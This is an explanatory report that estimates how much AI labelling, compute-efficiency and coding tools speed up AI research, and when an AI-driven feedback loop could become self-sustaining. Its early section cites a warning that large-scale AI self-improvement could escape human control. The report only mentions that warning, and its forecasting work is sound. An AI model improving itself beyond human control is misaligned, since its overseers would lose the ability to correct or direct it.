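# How far narrow AI tools speed up AI research: data labelling, compute efficiency and coding assistance

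## Where AI tools enter the making of an AI model

Researchers develop a modern AI model through a long series of experiments. They propose changes to the training data, the code or the design of the network, test each change on small models, and put the ones that work into one large training run. AI systems now label and write training data, make computation more efficient, and write much of the code. A narrow AI tool is a system that handles a bounded part of the research while people direct the whole. Economists, AI companies and governments want to know how much these tools speed up AI progress, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as "faster".

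AI systems were used to improve AI before today's coding assistants existed. Woodside (2023), in *Examples of AI Improving AI*, catalogued cases in which machine learning systems improved themselves, other such systems, or inputs such as hardware. In one case, an AI system rates a model's answers, a job that people used to do, and the model learns from the ratings. In another, an AI system designs circuits for GPUs, the chips on which most models train. The ratings affect only the model that learns from them, while a better circuit lowers the cost of training every model that later uses the chip. Woodside also recorded the warning that such self-improvement, on a large enough scale, could escape human control.

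### One idea, from proposal to final run

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A typical idea might be that a language model would learn mathematics better if its training text contained more worked solutions.

The researcher might start by asking a chatbot for variants of the idea and for reasons it could fail. AI systems can also help rank ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests), in some cases more accurately than human experts. Dropping a bad idea at this point saves the compute needed to test it.

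The team next prepares the training data. Web text runs to billions of pages, too many for people to read, so the team has a large model grade a sample of pages for how well they set out a solution. A small classifier that needs little compute learns from those grades and scores the rest. Alternatively, the large model rewrites ordinary pages as worked problems. The result is synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written or rewritten. In both cases, an AI labelling or writing tool does work that would otherwise need paid annotators, or that nobody would have attempted.

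Someone then has to write the filter, connect it to the training program and find the bugs. A coding assistant does much of this work, and developers use it again at every later stage that needs a script.

The team now trains two small models that differ only in their data, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. These trial runs use experimental compute. To save compute, an AI system rewrites a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix product, so that it finishes sooner and the same budget covers more trials. Researchers also have to spread the runs over many machines and watch for failures. AI systems could help with this too, but Chan and colleagues say that data on how well they do it is limited. AI systems already help analyse the results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs.

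If the gain holds, the laboratory includes the new filter in the final training run, along with dozens of other changes. The faster kernel saves money again in this run, which costs much more than the earlier ones. Afterwards the model learns from rated answers, and the AI rater from Woodside's catalogue supplies some of the ratings. Coding assistance mainly saves researchers' hours and a faster kernel saves chip time, while AI labelling can save annotators' hours and also improve the model. How much each tool is worth therefore depends on what the laboratory spends its money on.

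### What makes a tool narrow

A tool counts as narrow because of the job it is given, even if the software can do much more. A kernel optimiser is built only to take a program and a test and return a faster program. A coding agent is a general language model that can edit files, run programs, read the output and try again, and it could also plan an experiment or draft a contract. It is still a narrow tool when a researcher gives it a defined task, such as making the data loader accept a new file format, then judges the result and decides what to do next. The use stops being narrow once the agent picks the experiments, runs them and acts on the results with no person involved between those steps.

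Chan and colleagues describe a range of uses, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the entire research process. The range has no sharp dividing line, and a laboratory can move towards full automation with the tools it already has by checking their work less. An outsider who knows that an agent wrote a piece of code still does not know whether a person or an AI decided what the code was for.

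"Narrow" has another sense in the economics of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "narrow capabilities" to mean abilities that help to improve algorithms but do little for the wider economy. A fully autonomous AI researcher could be narrow in that sense, though it would not be a narrow tool.

### The inputs and what they cost

The five main inputs to AI research are researchers, data, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute. Inference compute is the computation used to run finished models, including agents that do research work. Training compute here means only the final training run. Laboratories publish little about how they divide their spending among the five.

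In the best-known estimate, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, calculated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The total is based on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute bought in 2024, and added this to the training figure because OpenAI has not explained how it separates the two categories. The press reports are based on investor documents from September 2024, which still contained projections for the last quarter. Epoch also inferred the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

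Because those inputs are so rough, one company's figure would be weak evidence on its own. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public, and found the same pattern. The money not spent on final training runs went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu note that they measured dollars and that exploratory work leaves chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

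Anthropic's 2026 IPO prospectus contains newer figures, but for different totals. Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of the company's operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives an estimate of how much compute went to training, research and the company's own use of its model Claude in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not disclose a further breakdown of that amount.

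| Company and period | What the share measures | Share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final runs in R&D compute ($5 billion) | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | Final runs in R&D compute ($141 million) | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Final runs in R&D compute ($216 million) | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, 2025 | All compute and infrastructure in operating expenses ($12.65 billion) | 58% | Reuters |
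| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Training, research and internal use in all compute ($8.95 billion) | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

Salaries are usually estimated at about a third of the cost of developing a model, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues. No newer estimate has appeared, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison. Its 2025 costs included compute and a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Subtracting both leaves about 30 per cent of operating expenses for staff, marketing and everything else, so staff accounted for at most that share. A third may therefore be too high for a frontier company today, though Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers, which isn't part of developing a model.

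If one accepts the older figures and treats everything other than salaries as compute, final runs account for about 7 per cent of the cost of development and the remaining R&D compute for about 60 per cent. This calculation is crude, partly because there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data, but it suggests that most of the benefit of a faster kernel comes in the trial runs, and that the size of a final run is a poor guide to the research behind it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its development as a whole probably used more, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

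Inference compute for research is the least documented input and perhaps the fastest-changing. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of spending, but they cite OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI has not disclosed the current share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company would come to use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers, compared with 20 per cent to generate synthetic data and 35 per cent for experiments. Those numbers are guesses, but even these forecasters, who expect extensive automation, expect experiments to use more compute than the AI researchers that design them.

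### Four quantities that people call "speed-up"

Reports on AI tools use "speed-up" for at least four different things. A *task speed-up* is how many times faster one task goes with the tool than without it. A *productivity uplift* is how many times as much useful work a person does with AI tools as without them. *Research effort* combines researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into one measure of input. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth as the average growth of these inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. The *pace of progress* is how fast the capabilities of new models improve.

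Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them on data-processing scripts. A coding assistant cuts the ten hours to one, a tenfold task speed-up. The same week's work now takes 31 hours, so the productivity uplift is 40/31, or about 1.29, provided she fills the nine free hours with work of equal value.

If every researcher in the laboratory gained as much and the laboratory added no chips, research effort would rise by a factor of about 1.09. This is 1.29 to the power of one third, assuming that salaries are a third of research spending and that each input is weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been roughly tripling every year through hiring and chip purchases. At that rate, a laboratory's research effort grows 9 per cent in four weeks without any assistant.

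Suppose also that the laboratory's methods then improve 9 per cent faster. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute, and the assistant does not change the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency and four- to fivefold in training compute, so on a logarithmic scale better methods supply a little over 40 per cent of the combined growth. The overall pace of progress therefore rises by slightly less than 4 per cent, which is too small to see in a chart of model capabilities, even though the tenfold figure was correct. The effect would be larger for a task that holds up the whole team, and formulas for bottlenecks can be used to calculate how much larger.

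### Three measures of progress

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If half the compute now gives the same result, efficiency has doubled. In a simple version of this measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

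Predicting text as well as GPT-2 is a modest goal, however, and progress towards it may not match progress in what users want from a model. Researchers cannot directly observe efficiency gains for broader capabilities, so they estimate how much extra compute alone should have improved those capabilities and attribute the rest to better methods, much as economists do with productivity. Errors in the compute figures distort the result, and those figures are uncertain for models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, to tenfold for the whole process. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found pretraining gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones, so a method that greatly improves a large training run may do little for a small one. Algorithmic efficiency also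 excludes the compute needed to run the finished model, so Chan and colleagues would like companies to report inference efficiency too.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It is based on a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, which places models and benchmarks on one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. A point does not correspond to any fixed amount of useful work, so Cunningham and colleagues have to choose a conversion to use the index in an economic model. The single score also hides uneven progress, since a model can gain points in mathematics while its judgement of research ideas stays the same.

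The *time horizon* measures a model's capability by how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. A model with a four-hour horizon at the 50 per cent level succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and may finish them in minutes. Such tests need tasks with a clear end and a reliable way to score the result, whereas real research, Chan and colleagues point out, has ambiguous objectives, messier feedback and work that people must coordinate across projects. They recommend reporting horizons at several success rates, because a researcher who has to check every result needs a different level of reliability from one who plans to build on it unchecked.

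## How much a faster task speeds up a whole research programme

A coding assistant shortens only the hours a researcher spends on code, so the rest of her week limits how much it can help. Amdahl's law gives the size of that limit. Gene Amdahl worked out the reasoning in 1967 for programs in which only part of the work could be split across processors, and the same arithmetic applies to a researcher's time.

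### Amdahl's law for a researcher's week

Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of her time on coding and 60 per cent on reading, planning, discussion and interpreting results. An assistant then doubles her coding speed. The coding now takes 20 per cent of the old week and everything else still takes 60, so she finishes in 80 per cent of the time and works 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. If a task takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the general formula is

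overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 1/(1 − f). Even if coding took no time, the researcher would still need 60 per cent of her old week for her other tasks, so she could work at most 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. Making coding ten times faster already lets her work 1.56 times as fast, so any large further gain has to come from speeding up other tasks.

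METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the limiting form, 1/(1 − f), which assumes that automated tasks never hold up the rest of the work. It starts from an educated guess that AI could do 25 to 50 per cent of the work of AI research in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. Most of the gain comes near full automation, since automating 90 per cent of the work makes research ten times faster and automating 99 per cent makes it a hundred times faster. Forecasters' assumptions about the period before full automation therefore affect their dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because its estimates of research speed-ups before that point are lower.

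### Adding experimental compute

A researcher who finishes her code sooner may only wait longer for chips. To include this, economists use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, L is effective labour (the number of researchers times their productivity) and E is experimental compute. All three equal 1 before the tool is introduced. The weight a measures how much labour matters at the start, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, the laboratory needs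 them in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone does not increase R. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = L^a · E^(1 − a).

Assume that labour has a weight of one third, in line with the older estimates of spending, and that compute is fixed. The assistant raises L to 1.25. With σ = 1, research effort rises to 1.25^(1/3), or about 1.08. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1 / ((1/3)/1.25 + 2/3), or about 1.07. This second case is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of the tasks that the assistant cannot speed up. Even with unlimited labour, the labour term would fall to zero and research effort would rise only to 1/(2/3) = 1.5.

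| Effective labour multiplied by | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (coding twice as fast) | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1.67 (instant coding) | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | No limit | No limit |

The choice among these three elasticities matters little for a tool that makes researchers 25 per cent more productive, but a great deal once AI supplies ten or a hundred times as much labour as people do. The dispute about σ therefore mostly concerns full automation.

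### The same example for compute and labels

A tool that saves compute raises E in the formula. Suppose one kernel takes 20 per cent of the chip time in a typical trial run and an AI system makes it twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the run now needs 90 per cent of its former compute. The same chips can carry out 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as many experiments, and with σ = 1 research effort rises by a factor of 1.11^(2/3), or about 1.07. This is about the same gain as from doubling everyone's coding speed, even though the kernel takes up a smaller share of compute than coding does of labour, because compute has twice the weight of labour. But such gains can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency can improve only by a factor of two.

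Labelling tools save money directly. Suppose a laboratory spends 30 per cent of its budget on researchers, 60 per cent on compute and 10 per cent on labels, and AI cuts the cost of labels to a twentieth of their old price. Labels then cost 0.5 per cent of the old budget, and all the inputs together cost 90.5 per cent of it. The same budget now buys 1/0.905, or about 1.1, times as much of everything, provided that the AI labels are as good as the old ones and the laboratory can hire people and get chips at the old prices. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the model if the AI labels are better than the human ones.

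All these shares are illustrative. If coding took 20 per cent of the week instead of 40, doubling its speed would raise research effort by less than 4 per cent.

### What spending shares can measure

Cunningham and colleagues derive a justification for using an input's share of spending as its weight. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each one buys the same amount of research. The price of each input is then proportional to the research that one more unit of it adds. With constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles research effort, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If salaries take a third of the budget, 1 per cent more labour gives a third of 1 per cent more research effort.

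The result holds only for small changes from the current mix. Every column of the table starts from the same shares, yet a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by anything from 1.49 to 16. Companies can also misjudge what their inputs are worth, and the shares would then reflect that mistake. Salaries pay for additional people, whereas a coding assistant makes existing staff faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work and that some valuable research is hard to do in parallel. Ten per cent more speed may therefore be worth more than ten per cent more staff, in which case a weight based on salaries would be too low for a coding assistant.

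Forecasters disagree about the weight on labour. METR assumes a labour share between 0.12 and 0.35. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested 0.55 for gains in researchers' speed, according to Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher. With σ = 1, a productivity uplift of 1.25 multiplies research effort by 1.03 at the lowest weight and by 1.13 at the highest, a much wider range than the first row of the table shows. Doubling research effort through labour alone would require an uplift of 3.5 at a weight of 0.55 and of 8 at a weight of one third.

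### When people, chips and money move

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, a researcher whose code has become cheap may choose projects that use more of it, such as a large automated sweep of settings in place of one carefully chosen run. Kwa allows for this by applying a CES function to the researcher's own time, with σ now describing how easily coding output can replace other output:

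productivity uplift = (f·s^(σ − 1) + 1 − f)^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0, this formula gives the researcher in the example an uplift of 1.25, the same as Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the formula becomes s^f, and her uplift rises to 2^0.4 = 1.32.

Kwa applied the formula to a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that coding used to take half of their time, that AI sped up nothing else and that a line of code was worth as much as before. If coding and other work are complements (σ = 0.5), the eightfold output implies that staff write code 23 times as fast and spend 17 per cent of their time on it. If the two are substitutes (σ = 2), staff write code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83 per cent of their time on it. Productivity rises by nearly the same factor in both cases, 2.75 and 2.91 respectively. The agreement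 is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to σ when output has grown about 7.4-fold, but it shows why the volume of output can be more informative than the speed of one task.

The larger doubt is that AI may write longer programs for the same function, and people may ask it for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Adjusting for verbosity and assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. He considers 2.5 a reasonable central figure and says that colleagues at METR disagree with him. The unadjusted uplift of 2.83 would multiply research effort by 1.77 with Greenblatt's weight, or by 1.41 with a weight of one third.

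A laboratory that runs its own model as a coding assistant also needs chips to run it, and if those chips come from experiments, part of the gain is lost. In the worked example with σ = 1, an assistant that used 5 per cent of experimental compute would cut the gain from 1.08 to 1.04, and one that used 10 per cent would cancel nearly all of it. OpenAI's reported hundredfold rise in the share of research compute devoted to internal coding suggests that this loss is growing.

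A laboratory can also move money from salaries to chips. With σ = 0.5 and fixed compute, unlimited labour raised research effort to at most 1.5 times its original level. But if labour became almost free, the laboratory could spend the salary third of its budget on chips. If chip prices stayed the same, compute would grow 1.5-fold and the limit would rise to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For today's coding assistant, this adjustment changes the result only in the third decimal place.

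### An estimate from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that the companies chose the cheapest mix of people and research compute, and estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee responded when wages changed relative to the price of compute.

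Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages for some years from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and filled the gaps using job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips that each company probably had at the time.

Two fitted versions of the production function give different estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution. In the compute version, research effort depends on labour and the raw amount of research compute, and σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The frontier-experiment version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This version gives a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model,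 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies increased their compute per employee by so much that wages took a smaller share of spending, which is how companies behave when they can replace one input with another. But if compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not do without it.

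For the coding assistant in the worked example, σ = 2.58 gives a gain of 1.08, as before. At σ = 0 the gain disappears, because a faster researcher would have no additional experiments to run.

The data are not good enough to distinguish these cases. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same σ, but if the true ratio varied, both estimates could be wrong. They acknowledge that the frontier-experiment version could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never varied. Training compute also appears on both sides of that version's equation, so its near-perfect fit is weak support for it.

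The estimate from the compute version is sensitive to the choice of data and price calculation. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The lower figure would make labour and compute weak complements, although its margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later described the findings as inconclusive.

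### The compute bottleneck

This argument matters beyond coding assistants because some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Sceptics reply that nobody can tell which idea works without testing it, that tests need chips, and that past some point extra automated researchers would only wait for the same chips. They add that ideas become harder to find, so each improvement needs more experiments than the last.

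Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies this objection. It uses estimates of σ from the wider economy to calculate how much unlimited labour could speed up software progress with fixed compute. One estimate, about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, gives a limit of roughly six times today's pace. The calculation weights labour and compute equally. The limit is much lower if compute has a weight of two thirds, as in the worked example.

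| Elasticity of substitution | Limit with compute weighted at one half | Limit with compute weighted at two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Forethought considers a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and concludes that the elasticity σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hold back progress only after AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. But with the heavier weight on compute, a σ of 0.83 implies a maximum below tenfold. Anyone who shares Forethought's intuition about the maximum speed must therefore assume either a higher σ or a smaller role for compute.

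Manufacturing may be a poor guide because researchers can make their experiments smaller. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size predicts the result at full size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Laboratories already extrapolate from small runs, but Chan, Winter and colleagues consider it unclear how well this works as the gap between small and frontier runs grows. Josephson (2025) gives evidence for doubt in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, citing University of Chicago research in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale were roughly those that needed the most compute to find and validate.

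Forethought offers a historical counterargument. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is hard to reconcile with researchers and experiments being perfect complements. They could still be weaker complements, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

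Choosing experiments better also produces more results from a fixed supply of chips. AI could help researchers drop weak ideas before testing them, design trials to answer more than one question and stop failing runs early. If a laboratory needs ten trials for each useful result and better choices reduce that to eight, its chips yield 1.25 times as many results. With σ = 1, that raises research effort to about 1.16 times its original level, roughly twice the gain from making every researcher 25 per cent more productive.

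Coding assistants can also save compute if they catch bugs before a run starts. If errors spoil a tenth of a laboratory's experimental compute and an assistant removes them all, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of about 1.07, or 1.16 when combined with the doubled coding speed. An assistant that introduces errors has the opposite effect. A calculation based only on hours saved would leave out both effects.

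Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many trials at the same level of capability with the same chips. Whether this removes the compute bottleneck depends on what the experiments are for. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they increase the effective compute for research and for training in the same proportion.

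Forethought objects more generally to the formula. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful, and estimates of σ tend to rise towards 1. These are good reasons to distrust a precise limit of six or thirty, but they apply equally to a forecast of no limit.

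Direct experiments would be more informative than further extrapolation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary both labour and compute across teams, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both.

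## When research gains compound and when they fade

In the worked examples, doubling everyone's coding speed, or the speed of one heavily used kernel, raised a laboratory's research effort by about 7 per cent. What such a gain is worth over the following years depends on how effort turns into better algorithms. Economists usually describe that step with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

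improvement in A per unit of time = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ measures how well research runs in parallel. When λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the improvements, and when it is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates other work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

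growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

When β is positive, each improvement increases the research needed for the next percentage gain. This matches the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

### What a one-off gain is worth

Suppose research effort has been growing steadily and a new tool permanently raises it 7 per cent above its old path. Efficiency immediately starts to grow faster. But as A rises above its old path, A^β rises too, which means further improvements take more effort and growth slows again. Growth returns to its old rate once A^β is above its old path by the same factor as R^λ. A is then 1.07^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been without the tool, and remains so.

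The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, the percentage by which 1 per cent more effort raises efficiency in the long run. When the returns equal 1, a 7 per cent increase in effort eventually makes algorithms 7 per cent more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by 7 per cent in about 22 days, so the tool puts the laboratory about three weeks ahead. The table shows how the lead builds up when λ and β are both 1.

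| Time since effort rose by 7% | Growth rate compared with the old one | Efficiency compared with its old path | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 7% higher | The same | None |
| 1 year | 2.2% higher | 4.7% higher | 15 days |
| 2 years | 0.7% higher | 6.2% higher | 20 days |
| Long run | The same | 7% higher | 22 days |

If λ and β are smaller but equal, the laboratory gains the same three weeks more slowly. The three weeks count only algorithmic progress. Because training compute is growing too, the lead in overall model capability is nine or ten days.

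If a steady supply of better tools added 7 per cent to effort every year, on top of hiring and chip purchases, effort would grow 3.21-fold a year instead of threefold. With returns of 1, efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate, and the faster pace would last as long as the new gains kept coming.

### The feedback loop and its threshold

AI could provide that supply itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Leaving aside feedback through revenue, their condition is

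returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

To see why the threshold is 1, suppose a laboratory finds a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Its models improve and research effort rises, which leads to a further efficiency gain equal to the first multiplied by the product of the three factors. If the product is 0.5, the 1 per cent leads to another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent and so on, for a total of 2 per cent, double the original gain. If the product is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before. AI can therefore contribute a good deal to its own improvement without any self-sustaining acceleration.

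Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research from the growth rates of efficiency and effort. In the Jones model, growth is steady only when R^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, so the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives returns of 1.

They estimate how capability responds to efficiency from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assuming that more efficient algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does. A tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points, or 6.5 points for each multiplication by e (about 2.7). The product then exceeds 1 if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Claude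 Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a one-point step, had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points below Opus 4.8. When it came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, fourfold growth is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, which would turn the three weeks' lead in the example into about seven weeks.

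### How firm the threshold is

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They consider the link from model capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their uplift, and the survey asked about people's own productivity, which is just one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 1.59, or about 3 per cent a point. The calculation also combines the uplift staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for a different model, Opus 4.8.

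The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points brought a 19 per cent gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow with capability, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

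The estimate of 1 for returns is also uncertain. The threefold growth in efficiency covers only pretraining. Using the tenfold estimate for the whole training process, with effort still tripling, would give returns of 2.1. But Cunningham and colleagues left out the growth of inference compute for research, and including it would make effort grow faster and lower the returns.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated higher returns using a different measure of effort. They counted published papers in three fields of AI and assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives these as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. A paper count gives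 more weight to productive researchers, but it misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections used in language models, which owe much to work in computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's growth after November 2022 to estimate the returns. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute gets a weight of two thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold. That puts the returns at 0.96, almost the same as Cunningham and colleagues' figure, so much of the disagreement seems to come from how effort is counted. Company figures also leave out the academic research that laboratories draw on. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

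This choice can reverse the result of the calibration. In the next table, the response of capability to efficiency stays at 6.5 and only the returns change.

| Basis for the returns to research | Returns | Extra effort per ECI point needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and compute (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 16% |
| Efficiency and effort both tripling (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 15% |
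| Papers on computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 12% |
| Papers on language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 8% |
| Efficiency growing tenfold, effort tripling | 2.1 | 7% |

An uplift of 9 per cent per point would exceed the last two of the five thresholds, but weighting for labour's share reduces it to 3 per cent, which is below all five.

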